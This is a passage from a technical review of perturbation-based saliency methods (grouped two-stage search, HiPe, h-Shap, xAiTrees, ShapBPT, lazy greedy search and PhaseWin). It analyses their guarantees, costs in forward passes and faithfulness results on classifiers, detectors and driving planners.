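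Adding a group to a collection can only enlarge the set of regions it covers, so the score can't fall. Gains also still diminish. If we add the same new group, one region at a time, to a small collection and to a larger one that contains it, no region adds more to the larger collection than to the smaller one, so the whole group doesn't either. The theorem of Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher then applies with groups in place of regions.

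The right-hand side of the inequality depends on the score of the best set of groups, which may score much lower than the best set of regions of the same size. Suppose 120 regions form 20 groups of six, and only six regions matter. Each of these six lies in a different group and adds 1/6 to the score regardless of which other regions are present. Together they score 1, but any single group, which also contains six regions, scores at most 1/6. The coarse stage can therefore select the best possible group, satisfying the inequality, and still return a set with only a sixth of the score that six regions can achieve.

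Under the proposition's assumptions, the best set of groups can't do worse than in this example. Let g be the number of regions per group, and take the best set of b · g regions. These regions lie in at most b · g groups, so they can be divided into g bundles that each touch at most b groups. Because gains diminish, the bundles' scores add up to at least the score of the whole set, so at least one bundle has 1/g of that score or more. The groups that contain this bundle score at least as much as the bundle. Combined with the proposition, this guarantees that the coarse stage reaches at least (1 − 1/e)/g of the best score for the same number of regions, or about 11% for groups of six. Yang and colleagues don't state this weaker bound, but it is the one that applies when comparing their search with a search over single regions.

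The proposition also covers only the sets at the borders between groups. It doesn't determine the order inside each group, which also affects insertion and deletion AUC. Gu and colleagues argue more generally that attribution by subset selection needs a good response curve along the whole ranking, not just a high score for the final set.

The planner's score probably doesn't meet the assumptions of Proposition A.1. With equal weights, F(S) + F(U∖S) = 0 for every set S, since hiding S and keeping only its complement are the same operation. The proof in the previous section relies on a constant sum like this, so the score is submodular only if it is additive. Yang and colleagues don't report their weights. If the weights are unequal, that proof doesn't apply, but there is still no reason to expect distances between paths to show diminishing returns. Monotonicity is also doubtful, because revealing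 one more region can push the planned path further from the original. Yang and colleagues present the result as a property of "an ideal submodular objective" and say they don't assume it holds for their own score. Proposition A.1 therefore shows that grouping preserves submodularity where it exists, but gives no guarantee for the planners.

### The test on three planners

The experiment tested three planners with published weights, UniAD, GenAD and BridgeAD, on 1,000 random samples from the validation set of nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. *Planning-oriented* networks such as UniAD learn from additional training signals, including how other road users move over time. *GenAD* (2024) introduced a generative planner that runs faster than UniAD, though UniAD had lower collision rates in that paper's tests. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) introduced BridgeAD, which also uses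 its own earlier predictions and plans.

Yang and colleagues compared their search with RISE and with EAGLE, which represents exhaustive greedy search, using the same regions and masking for all three. Besides insertion and deletion AUC, they report a high-budget score, which they describe as the average planning score in the part of the insertion test where a large share of the input is visible. A higher score is better. The numbers after ± are half-widths of 95% confidence intervals from 100 bootstrap resamples of whole scenes, drawn with replacement.

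| Planner | Method | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | High-budget score | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.652 ± 0.129 | 0.424 ± 0.144 | 0.609 ± 0.177 | 320.0 |
| BridgeAD | EAGLE | 0.813 ± 0.026 | 0.151 ± 0.019 | 0.845 ± 0.049 | 1,289.4 |
| BridgeAD | Two-stage | 0.769 ± 0.094 | 0.210 ± 0.058 | 0.775 ± 0.111 | 267.6 |
| UniAD | RISE | 0.735 ± 0.033 | 0.340 ± 0.045 | 0.688 ± 0.065 | 1,539.0 |
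| UniAD | EAGLE | 0.876 ± 0.019 | 0.153 ± 0.026 | 0.900 ± 0.032 | 6,360.6 |
| UniAD | Two-stage | 0.776 ± 0.026 | 0.154 ± 0.031 | 0.753 ± 0.051 | 1,269.8 |
| GenAD | RISE | 0.594 ± 0.139 | 0.252 ± 0.087 | 0.483 ± 0.204 | 203.4 |
| GenAD | EAGLE | 0.836 ± 0.057 | 0.082 ± 0.042 | 0.834 ± 0.067 | 658.4 |
| GenAD | Two-stage | 0.778 ± 0.077 | 0.109 ± 0.030 | 0.729 ± 0.114 | 173.6 |

The recovered shares, with RISE as the baseline, make the results easier to compare:

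| Planner | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | High-budget score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 73% | 78% | 70% |
| UniAD | 29% | 99% | 31% |
| GenAD | 76% | 84% | 70% |

The claim that the two-stage search leads RISE widely and trails EAGLE narrowly holds for BridgeAD and GenAD, where its scores are closer to EAGLE's than to RISE's on all three measures. On UniAD, the claim holds only for deletion. The high-budget score there is 0.065 better than RISE's but 0.147 worse than EAGLE's, and insertion shows the same pattern. Removing regions in the two-stage order disturbs UniAD's path as quickly as removing them in the greedy order, but revealing them in the two-stage order restores the path much more slowly.

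The confidence intervals weaken the claim further. The intervals of the two-stage search and RISE overlap on all three planners for insertion AUC and the high-budget score, and are separate on all three only for deletion. The intervals of the two-stage search and EAGLE are separate on UniAD for insertion and the high-budget score, and overlap in the other seven comparisons. So the clearest losses in the experiment are on UniAD, where Yang and colleagues emphasize a tie. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two methods are equally good, especially when both explain the same samples. An interval for the per-sample difference between the methods would probably be narrower, but Yang and colleagues don't report one.

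Two of the measures are also hard to interpret. The score F is built from distances, but all the AUCs lie between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues don't explain the conversion, so readers can't convert a gap of 0.100 into metres on the road. The high-budget score is lower than the insertion AUC in six of the nine rows. One would expect it to be higher, because a planner that sees most of the input should stay closer to its original path than it does on average over the whole curve.

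### Whether EAGLE solves the problem exactly

Yang and colleagues call EAGLE an upper bound on faithfulness that solves the ordering problem exactly. This conflicts with their statement that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of regions. Chen and colleagues use greedy search in EAGLE because the problem is NP-hard. They tested EAGLE with 36 to 64 regions, far too many to score every set.

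Greedy search is not an upper bound either. PhaseWin scored slightly higher in locating objects, and the margin can be wider. On photographs that the classifier CLIP ViT-L/14 labelled correctly, Gu and colleagues raised the insertion AUC of greedy search from 0.843 to 0.868 by giving it a better starting set. EAGLE is exact only in that it rescores every remaining region in every round, so the recovered shares above measure how close the two-stage search comes to EAGLE, not to the best possible ranking.

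### Running times and missing counts

The two-stage search was 4.8 times as fast as EAGLE on BridgeAD, 5.0 times on UniAD and 3.8 times on GenAD. It also took about 15 to 17% less time than RISE. The comparison with RISE depends on how many random masks RISE used, since halving that number would roughly halve its running time and make its maps noisier.

Yang and colleagues don't report the number of regions or groups, the baseline value for hidden regions, or the hardware in the main text or the appendices. They also don't specify whether the timed version refined its groups in parallel. Without these details, readers can't check the running times against a count of forward passes or tell how much faster the search could have been.

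If the groups were about equal in size and running time was proportional to the number of passes, the formula for the number of passes limits the possible numbers of regions and groups. With 36 regions (six per camera), the method can be at most about 5 times faster, using nine groups and 270 passes instead of 1,332. With 120 regions, a speedup of about 5 times would mean a poor choice of group count, either about 5 or about 50, since one group per camera would give 5.7 times. If the counts had been the same for all three planners, the formula would predict the same speedup for each, so the lower figure for GenAD suggests that something differed.

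EAGLE took about 4 times as long as RISE on BridgeAD and UniAD, which allows a rough guess at the number of regions. If RISE used 4,000 masks, as Petsiuk and colleagues did for one of their classifiers, EAGLE needed about 16,000 passes, which corresponds to some 127 regions. With 8,000 masks, the estimate rises to about 180. In either case, a better number of groups would have made the two-stage search at least twice as fast, though perhaps with a different loss of faithfulness.

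Even with the saving, one explanation took from 3 minutes on GenAD to 21 minutes on UniAD. Yang and colleagues call this running time the main limitation of their method, since it rules out monitoring a planner while the car is driving.

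## Splitting only the parts that pass a test

The two-stage search ranks groups before single regions, but it still ranks every region. Other methods use a hierarchy to skip some regions altogether. They test a large part of the picture, divide it only if the test shows an effect, and otherwise ignore everything inside it. This is called pruning, and how much it saves depends on how many regions matter and where they are.

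### Counting passes on a grid of 64 cells

Suppose a program divides a picture into an 8 by 8 grid of cells, and the classifier responds strongly whenever at least one relevant cell is visible. The program shows the classifier one quadrant at a time, with the rest hidden. If a quadrant produces a strong response, the program divides it into four blocks of 2 by 2 cells and tests each block. It then divides the successful blocks into single cells. Each test takes one forward pass.

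With one relevant cell, one quadrant passes the test, then one block, so the search takes 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 forward passes. If there are eight relevant cells, two in each quadrant and all in different blocks, then all four quadrants pass the test, and so do 8 of the 16 blocks. The search then takes 4 + 16 + 32 = 52 forward passes. If the eight cells instead fill two blocks in the same quadrant, it takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16.

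| Search | One relevant cell | Eight cells in two blocks | Eight scattered cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide only the parts that pass | 12 | 16 | 52 |
| Test every cell once, alone | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Exhaustive greedy search, sufficiency only | 2,080 | 2,080 | 2,080 |

Most of the reduction in passes compared with greedy search comes from testing each cell only once. The hierarchy then cuts the number of passes by a further factor of five when one cell is relevant, but by only 19% when eight scattered cells are. With 16 relevant cells in 16 different blocks, the hierarchy would take 84 passes, more than testing every cell individually. The hierarchy helps more on larger grids. Finding one relevant cell among 1,024 takes 20 passes, because each additional level adds only four.

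The search also doesn't fully rank the cells. It separates relevant cells from irrelevant ones but doesn't order the cells within either set.

### Hierarchical Perturbation

Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, built a pruned search that hides parts instead of showing them alone. Their method, Hierarchical Perturbation or HiPe, starts with a grid of d by d cells, where d is the base-2 logarithm of the picture's shorter side, rounded up. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 8. The search then repeats these steps:

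1. Slide a block of 2 by 2 cells across the grid, one cell at a time. Neighbouring blocks overlap by half, so a feature on the border of one block lies well inside another.
2. Overwrite each block with its own average colour, run the network, and record how far the response falls. If it rises, record zero.
3. Add the recorded drop to a running map at every pixel in the block. (The printed formula, read literally, would add it everywhere else.)
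4. Double d, which halves the width of the blocks. In the next round, test only blocks that contain a pixel at or above the midpoint between the lowest and highest values on the map.

The map starts at zero everywhere, so every block passes the test in the first round. The search stops when no block passes or when d exceeds a quarter of the shorter side. The 224-pixel picture allows at most three rounds, with 49, 225 and 961 blocks, so the search would take about 1,235 forward passes if every block passed the test.

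The midpoint is a strict threshold when one area dominates. If the strongest area has a value of 0.50 on the map, the weakest has 0 and a third has 0.20, the threshold is 0.25 and the search stops examining the third area. Cooper and colleagues chose the midpoint for this reason. In a toy test with one bright spot, it gave maps similar to those from an average-based threshold and needed fewer masks. HiPe stops refining an area that fails, but keeps its coarse value on the map instead of setting it to zero.

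The claim that HiPe is more than 20 times as fast as earlier methods comes from a timing test with the image classifier ResNet50 on one consumer graphics card. Cooper and colleagues averaged the times over 1,000 random samples, explaining one random class for each. The table gives the times for MS COCO, with insertion and deletion AUC and the pointing game score, which is the percentage of maps whose highest point falls on the labelled object. Extremal Perturbation adjusts a mask by gradient descent to maximise its effect on the output. Grad-CAM reads gradients and activations from inside the network.

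| Method | Seconds per map | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPe | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 54.6% |
| RISE | 25.87 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 55.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 53.4 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 55.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 57.3% |

HiPe was 28 times as fast as RISE and 57 times as fast as Extremal Perturbation. The comparison with RISE again depends on the number of masks. If RISE used the 8,000 masks that its developers chose for ResNet50, HiPe took as long as roughly 290 passes. Exhaustive greedy search with a two-sided score needs about that many for 16 or 17 regions. If RISE used 2,000 masks instead, HiPe would be only about seven times as fast.

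HiPe was faster than RISE and had a better insertion AUC, but its deletion AUC was worse and its pointing score was slightly worse. The pattern was the same on the second image collection in the test. Grad-CAM was about 30 times faster than HiPe and did about as well, so HiPe makes most sense for networks whose internals the user can't access.

### h-Shap and the multiple-instance assumption

HiPe judges each block by a single comparison with the complete picture. h-Shap, which Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, introduced, judges a part by its Shapley value, its average contribution over all orders in which one could add the parts. For m parts, the Shapley value of part i is

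φᵢ = sum over all sets C without i of [|C|! · (m − |C| − 1)! / m!] · [f(C ∪ {i}) − f(C)]

where |C| is the number of parts in C. An exact calculation needs the response to all 2ᵐ sets, but for four quadrants there are only 16. h-Shap therefore computes the values among four quadrants, keeps those above a threshold τ, divides each into four, and repeats the calculation inside it with everything else hidden. It stops at a minimum size s. The final map gives every pixel in the surviving parts the same weight and every other pixel zero.

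The method is exact if the response is 1 when at least one relevant feature is visible and 0 otherwise, which Teneggi and colleagues call the multiple-instance assumption. A network that detects infected cells in a blood sample should meet this condition, since one infected cell is enough for a positive answer.

The proof has two parts. First, the k relevant pixels are interchangeable, so they have the same Shapley value. Irrelevant pixels get 0, and the values add up to the total response of 1, so each relevant pixel gets 1/k. Second, a part with no relevant pixel never changes the response, so its value is 0 and the search can safely drop it. A part with at least one relevant pixel raises the response from 0 to 1 when added first, so its value is positive and the search keeps it. If τ = 0 and the search continues down to single pixels, it finds exactly the k relevant pixels and gives each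 a weight of 1/k.

Stopping earlier makes the map coarser, but if each surviving part contains s pixels, the cosine similarity between the exact map and h-Shap's map is still at least 1/√s. The similarity is lowest when each part contains only one relevant pixel. For parts of 4 by 4 pixels, the lower bound is only 0.25.

Each division takes 16 passes, so finding k relevant pixels or cells among n takes at most 16 · k · log₄(n) passes. On the grid of 64 cells, that is 48 passes for one relevant cell. For the eight scattered cells, h-Shap divides 13 parts (the whole picture, four quadrants and eight blocks), which takes 208 passes. The simple test from the worked example found the same cells in 12 and 52 passes, respectively. Under the multiple-instance assumption, a part has a positive Shapley value exactly when it produces a response on its own, so the other sets add no information. The extra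 passes can help only when the assumption fails, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on three yes-or-no tasks:

- finding a cross among coloured shapes in small synthetic images
- finding malaria parasites at one stage of their life cycle in images of 1,200 by 1,600 pixels
- finding a green traffic light in street scenes

They compared each map with the known location of the object, using the F1 score, which combines how much of the object the map covers with how much of the map lies on the object. h-Shap scored higher than the other methods based on Shapley values and ran 10 to 100 times as fast. Only Grad-CAM was faster, and it was less accurate.

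These tasks suit the assumption unusually well because a single object determines the answer, but it can still fail. On a malaria image, the map was good when the minimum patch size was somewhat smaller than a cell, but it failed at 5 by 5 pixels because the network can't recognize a parasite from such a small piece.

### How pruning loses evidence

A pruned search loses different evidence depending on whether it tests parts by hiding them or by showing them alone. In the bicycle example, the classifier gave 0.90 for both wheels together, 0.10 for one wheel and 0.30 for the road. Suppose each wheel and the road lie in separate quadrants. If the program shows each quadrant alone and requires a response of at least 0.20, it drops both wheels and keeps the road. If it hid each quadrant instead, it would keep both wheels and drop the road, just as necessity favoured the wheels in the two-sided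 score.

The opposite happens with the two equally clear dogs, since hiding either one has little effect. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in HiPe, giving the example of a kitchen where hiding the oven and the microwave together lowers the response by more than the sum of the separate drops. HiPe can't detect this because it hides only one place at a time, but RISE can if it uses enough random masks.

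Shapley values account for both kinds of combination, but in h-Shap they do so only among parts of the same parent. If a blank picture gives a response of 0, the top-level values in the bicycle example are 0.36 for each wheel's quadrant and 0.18 for the road's. With a threshold of 0.15, all three pass. When the program searches the first wheel's quadrant, however, it hides the second wheel, so the values of the four blocks there add up to only 0.10. If the wheel lies in one block, that block fails, and the same happens to the second wheel. If the road also lies in one block, that block has a value of 0.30 and passes. The final map therefore shows only the road, although the top level correctly ranked the wheels above it. The fixed prefix of the two-stage search avoids this particular problem.

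Pruning also fails when a large part contains evidence both for and against the answer. Suppose a classifier chooses between "dog" and "cat", and both animals sit in the same corner of an otherwise empty room. The probability of "dog" is 0.50 for the complete picture, 0.95 with the cat hidden and 0.05 with the dog hidden. With the whole corner hidden, it is 0.50 again because no evidence remains for either animal. The test therefore finds no effect, and the search discards the only relevant corner. h-Shap would do the same, since the corner's Shapley value is zero. The multiple-instance assumption excludes such cases because it implies that revealing a region can never lower the response.

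Starting with smaller parts makes this kind of cancellation less likely but takes more passes. HiPe's first blocks each cover a sixteenth of a 224-pixel picture, while h-Shap starts with quarters. The search also can't correct an early mistake, because it never returns to a discarded part.

The effect on insertion AUC depends on what the search discards. In the photograph of the single dog on the lawn, the ranking head, body, lawn, sky has an insertion AUC of 0.80. If a search keeps only the head and puts the other three regions in random order, the average AUC falls to 0.75. The loss is modest because the search kept the most important region, and it would have been much larger if the search had discarded the head.

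### Fixed grids and trees that follow the picture

A grid can also cut through the object the search is meant to find. Teneggi and colleagues suggest averaging the maps from several shifted grids, but each shift would require a new search. They also mention hierarchies adapted to the image, which two later methods use.

*Reasoning with trees* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2024) introduced xAiTrees, which builds a tree of regions by repeatedly merging similar neighbours until the whole picture is one region. It can judge similarity from the edges in the picture or from a gradient map of the network. It then hides each region above a minimum size and measures the effect, without pruning any branches. Smaller regions inherit importance from the larger ones that contain them, so a dog's eyes gain importance from the dog's face, but its owner's eyes don't.

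The researchers hid the areas that each method rated most important and counted how often the classifier changed its answer. For the network VGG-16 on pictures of cats and dogs, the answer changed for 63% of images with the best version of xAiTrees, 7% with LIME (which fits a simple model to the responses on randomly masked superpixels) and 5% with a sliding window. Part of this difference may come from xAiTrees hiding more of each picture. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues also report the average effect per hidden pixel, and on this measure the sliding window was about five times as effective as that version of xAiTrees, while LIME was about equal to it. In the opposite test, they left only the selected areas visible, so fewer changes are better. The classifier changed its answer for 4% of the same images with xAiTrees and 16% with LIME. With ResNet18 on the small CIFAR-10 pictures, LIME was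 slightly better, at 30% compared with 32%.

ShapBPT combines such a tree with Shapley values. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, build a binary partition tree, in which every part has exactly two halves. Starting from single pixels, they keep merging the two neighbouring parts with the smallest value of

colour range² · area · √perimeter

where all three quantities describe the merged part. The colour term keeps different objects apart, and the area term keeps the tree balanced. Without the colour term, the best overlap between the map and the labelled object fell by 24%.

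To assign importance, they use Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players who belong to fixed teams. If T₁ and T₂ are the halves of a part and Q is a set of other parts that are already visible, then

value of T₁ given Q = ½ · (value of T₁ with Q visible) + ½ · (value of T₁ with Q and T₂ visible)

ShapBPT applies this rule at every level. At the lowest level, the value is the marginal gain f(Q ∪ T₁) − f(Q). Unlike h-Shap, ShapBPT therefore evaluates small parts both with distant parts visible and with them hidden. If the two bicycle wheels lie in opposite halves of the picture, half the weight in the first wheel's value comes from cases where the second is visible.

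This takes more passes. Each division takes two passes for every combination of visible parts, and the total roughly quadruples with each level of the tree. A balanced tree with twice as many regions is only one level deeper, so the number of passes grows with the square of the number of regions, as it does for greedy search. Rashid and colleagues describe the same growth as exponential in the depth of the tree. Dividing 64 cells completely would take 2,730 passes.

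ShapBPT stops after a fixed budget of 100, 500 or 1,000 passes and spreads the value of each undivided part evenly over its pixels. Every pixel therefore gets a value, but the map stays coarse where parts were not divided further. According to the main text, the search always divides the part with the largest total value, so a part whose supporting and opposing evidence cancel out may stay undivided. The pseudocode in the appendix instead orders parts by a weight that depends only on their depth.

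Rashid and colleagues compared their tree with a rectangular grid, using the same Owen formula and budgets, so only the hierarchy differed. The tree did better on average across seven experiments with classifiers, an object detector and other models, but its advantage in faithfulness varied by model. With ResNet50, the grid had a slightly better insertion AUC and a worse deletion AUC. The tree did better on both measures with two vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

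Another experiment replaced the network with a formula that returns the visible share of the labelled object. The grid needed a much larger budget than the tree to reach the same scores, which shows that the tree follows outlines efficiently. But the formula has no interactions, so the experiment doesn't test how well either hierarchy handles evidence that matters only in combination.

In a small study, 20 graduate students ranked maps for four images by how helpful they were. They ranked the tree's maps first in 51% of cases and the grid's in 6%. This supports using the tree to draw readable maps, but readability is different from faithfulness. According to ShapBPT's *Theory and intuition*, the published software offers both hierarchies, so readers can compare them on their own networks.

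None of the four papers compares its method with exhaustive greedy search. HiPe and h-Shap appeared in 2021, before the greedy methods of 2024, but ShapBPT's tests also leave out those greedy methods. A recovered share therefore cannot be calculated for any of the four papers' methods from their published results. A direct comparison would also need a rule for ordering the regions that pruning leaves tied.

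## Rescoring fewer candidates at each step

With 50 regions, exhaustive greedy search scores 1,275 sets to place 50 regions, so about 96% of the scores don't lead to a choice. Many of these scores are for regions that did badly one step earlier and are unlikely to be chosen now. A search can keep single regions as its units and still use fewer forward passes by rescoring only some of them at each step, but it then needs a rule for deciding which old scores to rely on.

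### Lazy greedy search

Michel Minoux published such a rule, called lazy greedy search, in 1978. The search scores every region once and sorts the regions by marginal gain. At each later step, it rescores the region at the top of the list. If the region stays at the top with its new gain, the search adds it to the ranking. If not, the region moves down the list and the search rescores the new top region.

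Under a submodular score, a region's gain never increases as the set grows, so each old gain is an upper bound on the current one. If a region's new gain is larger than the old gains of all the others, it is also larger than their current gains. Lazy greedy search therefore returns the same ranking as exhaustive greedy search, apart from ties, and has the same (1 − 1/e) guarantee.

On the dog photograph, the first round gives gains of 0.525 for the head, 0.225 for the body, 0.025 for the lawn and 0 for the sky. After adding the head, lazy greedy search rescores the body and gets 0.25. This is more than the lawn's earlier gain of 0.025, so the search adds the body without rescoring the lawn or the sky. It scores 7 sets in total instead of 10 and finds the same ranking.

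However, the body's gain rose from 0.225 to 0.25 once the head was visible, so its old gain was not an upper bound. This did no harm here, but it would have if the body's new gain had been 0.15 and the lawn's had risen from 0.025 to 0.30. The search would then have added the body without rescoring the lawn, which would have been the better choice. A two-sided score with equal weights is submodular only if it is additive, so lazy greedy search has no guarantee for the scores in Visual Precision Search and EAGLE.

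In the best case, lazy greedy search scores one set per step after the first round, so 50 regions take 99 sets instead of the 1,275 that exhaustive greedy search scores. In the worst case, it scores all 1,275. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical speedup at about 1.3 times but describes no experiment behind this figure. It also states that choosing k of m regions takes about 0.7 · m · k evaluations. For a full ranking, that would be more than the roughly 0.5 · m² of exhaustive greedy search, so the intended figure is probably 70% of greedy search's evaluations.

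### Random samples and streams

Baharan Mirzasoleiman and colleagues proposed stochastic greedy search in 2015. At each step, it scores a random sample of the remaining regions and adds the one that raises the score most. To choose k of n regions, it needs samples of about (n/k) · ln(1/ε) regions, where ε is the extra loss the user accepts. If the score is monotone and submodular, the chosen set's score is on average at least 1 − 1/e − ε times the best possible score for k regions.

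This guarantee is of little use for a ranking. A full ranking has k = n, so with ε = 0.1 the sample shrinks to about three regions. The guarantee then covers only the set of all n regions, which is the same in any order. The most important of 50 regions has a 6% chance of being in the first sample. Even if the search picks it as soon as it is sampled, it ends up in 13th place on average. Chen and colleagues reject random sampling because it can miss the most important regions.

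In 2017, Ethan Elenberg and colleagues applied a streaming method to explanations of neural networks. A streaming search goes through the regions one at a time, in random order, and keeps a region if its marginal gain exceeds a threshold. It never returns to a region it has skipped. The right threshold isn't known in advance, so the search tries several in parallel, and each requires at most n scores.

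The streaming guarantee needs only weak submodularity, which means that the separate gains of several regions add up to at least a fixed fraction of their joint gain. The smaller this fraction, the weaker the guarantee. In the bicycle example, if we score by sufficiency alone and the response to a blank picture is 0, each wheel adds 0.10 on its own and the two add 0.90 together, so the fraction is at most 22%. According to Chen and colleagues, the streaming method was more efficient than LIME and gave similar results. But it returns a set of regions rather than a ranking, so computing insertion and deletion AUC would require a rule for ordering the regions.

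### How PhaseWin works

PhaseWin was designed for full rankings. It also reuses old gains, but it refreshes them from time to time by rescoring all the regions still in play. It works in phases, each with six steps:

1. Score every region in the pool together with the regions already chosen. This is the global scan.
2. Add the region with the largest gain to the ranking. This region is the anchor, and its gain is the reference gain.
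3. Compare the other gains from the scan with two thresholds, which are fixed fractions of the reference gain. Regions above the upper threshold become candidates in this phase, regions below the lower one drop out, and the rest wait for the next phase.
4. Sort the candidates by their gains from the scan and put the first few in a window. The others queue behind them.
5. Rescore one or more regions in the window. If a new gain is below a fixed fraction of the reference gain, end the phase.
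6. Otherwise, add the region to the ranking or postpone it so that the search can try other candidates first. When the search adds a region, that region's gain becomes the new reference gain, and the next candidate in the queue enters the window.

Gu and colleagues describe four policies for step 5. The simplest rescores only the top region in the window. Another rescores every region whose old gain exceeds a certain fraction of the largest old gain in the window.

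The pseudocode doesn't specify where the regions that drop out in step 3 belong in the final ranking, but Gu and colleagues set the lower threshold so low that regions rarely drop out. In the 2025 conference version, candidates left over at the end of a phase return to the pool for the next scan. That version ends a phase after a low gain only with a certain probability, and it adds a random sample of weaker regions to the candidates. Gu and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds and report a variance below 2%.

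### One phase on six regions

Suppose the program cuts the dog photograph into six regions: head, ear, body, legs, lawn and sky. The upper threshold is 40% of the reference gain, the lower threshold is 5%, and a phase ends when a new gain is below 30% of the reference gain. The window holds two regions, and the search rescores only the top one. All the gains are invented.

The global scan gives 0.30 for the head, 0.25 for the ear, 0.20 for the body, 0.13 for the legs, 0.05 for the lawn and 0.01 for the sky. The head becomes the anchor, so the thresholds are 0.12 and 0.015. The ear, body and legs become candidates, the lawn waits for the next phase, and the sky drops out. The phase continues as follows:

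| Region rescored | Old gain | New gain | Phase ends below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Postponed, because the body may do better |
| Body | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.090 | Added |
| Ear | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.054 | Added |
| Legs | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.042 | Phase ends |

The ear loses much of its value once the head is visible, because the two regions carry similar evidence. The phase scores ten sets to rank the head, body and ear, while exhaustive greedy search would score 15 to rank three regions. Both would choose the same three, as long as no gain has risen among the regions that PhaseWin didn't rescore. The next phase scans only the legs and the lawn.

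Lazy greedy search would have scored the same ten sets, but it would then continue with its old list, while PhaseWin starts a new scan. If the lawn's gain has risen in the meantime, the new scan will detect it. PhaseWin therefore depends less on submodularity, but it has to run a new scan in every phase.

### The linear-cost theorem

Gu and colleagues prove that the number of forward passes grows only linearly with the number of regions if a few blocks of regions account for most of the score. Suppose the regions form q blocks, such as the dog's head, its body and the lawn. The theorem assumes that the score has the form

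F(S) = Φ(blocks with at least one region in S) + R(S)

Here Φ is a monotone submodular score for blocks, and R is a small remainder. Any single region adds less to R than a new block adds to Φ.

Under this assumption, a region from a new block always gains more than a region from a block that is already represented. As long as the pool still contains a new block, the anchor of each phase comes from one. There are therefore at most q such phases, plus one for the remainder. Each phase scans at most n regions and then rescores some of them in the window, so the total cost is at most proportional to

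(q + 1) · n · (f(ω) + 1)

where ω is the size of the window and f(ω) is the number of regions rescored each time the search goes through it. If q and ω stay the same as n grows, the cost is linear in n.

However, the assumption can't hold for the score that PhaseWin uses in these experiments, which gives equal weight to sufficiency and necessity. For such a score, F(S) + F(U∖S) is the same for every set S. Comparing a single region r with the empty set gives

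F({r}) − F(∅) = F(U) − F(U∖{r})

A region therefore gains as much when it comes last as when it comes first. In the original dog photograph with four regions, the head gains 0.525 either way. But the theorem assumes that a region gains a lot when it is the first visible region in its block and little once others from that block are visible. Both can be true only if every block has a single region. Then q equals n, and the bound is quadratic again. Gu and colleagues don't discuss this conflict, which also affects their faithfulness guarantees because they rest on the same assumption.

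The theorem could still apply to a search that uses sufficiency alone, but the assumption becomes less plausible as the regions get smaller, because a single region has to represent its whole block. h-Shap failed on the malaria images for a similar reason when its patches were only 5 by 5 pixels.

The theorem therefore doesn't explain PhaseWin's savings, but Gu and colleagues measured them by counting passes for the detector Grounding DINO on MS COCO, with a window of 16 regions and the same exit rule throughout. PhaseWin took 537 passes for 50 regions, 707 for 64 and 1,193 for 100. Doubling the number of regions from 50 to 100 multiplied the passes by 2.2, which is close to linear growth.

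But the main results for 100 regions use a window of 32 and a stricter exit tolerance. With these settings, PhaseWin took 2,853 passes, 5.3 times as many as for 50 regions, which is faster than quadratic growth. The growth is close to linear only if the window stays the same, and the paper doesn't report the insertion AUC for 100 regions with the smaller window.

### PhaseWin compared with greedy search

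The table compares PhaseWin with exhaustive greedy search using the same regions and score. Except in the caption test, the images are ones the classifier or detector handled correctly. The recovered share uses RISE, the random masking method, as its baseline.

| Task and model | Regions requested | Greedy passes | PhaseWin passes | Greedy insertion AUC | PhaseWin insertion AUC | Recovered share |
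|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 50 | 1,736 | 872 | 0.824 | 0.799 | 87% |
| Classification, CLIP RN101 | 50 | 1,737 | 951 | 0.653 | 0.598 | 71% |
| Classification, ResNet-101 | 50 | 1,744 | 908 | 0.793 | 0.767 | 86% |
| COCO detection, Grounding DINO | 50 | 2,549 | 537 | 0.520 | 0.479 | 48% |
| COCO detection, Grounding DINO | 100 | 10,100 | 2,853 | 0.546 | 0.514 | 70% |
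| RefCOCO, Grounding DINO | 50 | 2,291 | 630 | 0.728 | 0.701 | 76% |
| COCO detection, Florence-2 | 50 | 2,548 | 2,184 | 0.768 | 0.762 | 69% |
| Captions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64 | 4,169 | 1,413 | 0.641 | 0.635 | 93% |
| Captions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64 | 2,932 | 1,402 | 0.628 | 0.616 | 83% |

On the classifiers, PhaseWin roughly halved the number of passes. It also outperformed the random methods with fewer passes. With CLIP ViT-L/14, the better random method was HSIC, which measures the statistical dependence between random masks and the response. HSIC took 1,536 passes and reached an insertion AUC of 0.676. A minority of unstable images accounts for much of PhaseWin's loss on classifiers, and the loss is larger when the classifier is wrong.

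PhaseWin's saving in passes over greedy search was largest for Grounding DINO, but so was its loss of faithfulness. With 50 regions on COCO, PhaseWin used about a fifth as many passes as greedy search and about a ninth as many as RISE. On insertion, it recovered less than half of greedy search's advantage over RISE. Its deletion AUC of 0.042 was slightly worse than RISE's 0.040, although greedy search was only a little better than RISE at 0.038.

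In the conference version, Gu and colleagues claim that PhaseWin retains over 95% of greedy search's faithfulness with about 20% of the passes. On correctly handled images, PhaseWin doesn't meet both figures in any of their comparisons where the two methods use the same number of regions. With 50 regions and Grounding DINO, it retained 92% of greedy search's insertion AUC on COCO with 21% of the passes, 96% on RefCOCO with 28%, and 90% on rare object categories from LVIS with 18%.

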